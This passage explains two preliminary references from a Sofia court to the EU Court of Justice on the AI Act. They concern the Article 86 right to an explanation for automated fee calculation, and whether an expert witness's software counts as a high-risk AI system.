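The Court of Justice could overrule the guidelines, and a court in Sofia has sent it two cases that involve the Act. In the first, from November 2024, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). If the company's software only multiplied minutes by a price, it would be basic data processing under paragraph 46 of the guidelines, and Article 86 would not apply.

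The second case is a dispute between two insurers. An expert witness prepared a report with software that the Sofia court describes as generating "automated outcomes" or using "elements of artificial intelligence". That description covers both programs the Commission counts as AI and programs it doesn't. The court asks whether such software is a high-risk AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, suggests that on a literal reading it is not. The relevant high-risk category covers tools used by or on behalf of a judicial authority, and an expert witness isn't one. The Court of Justice could therefore answer without deciding whether the software is AI.
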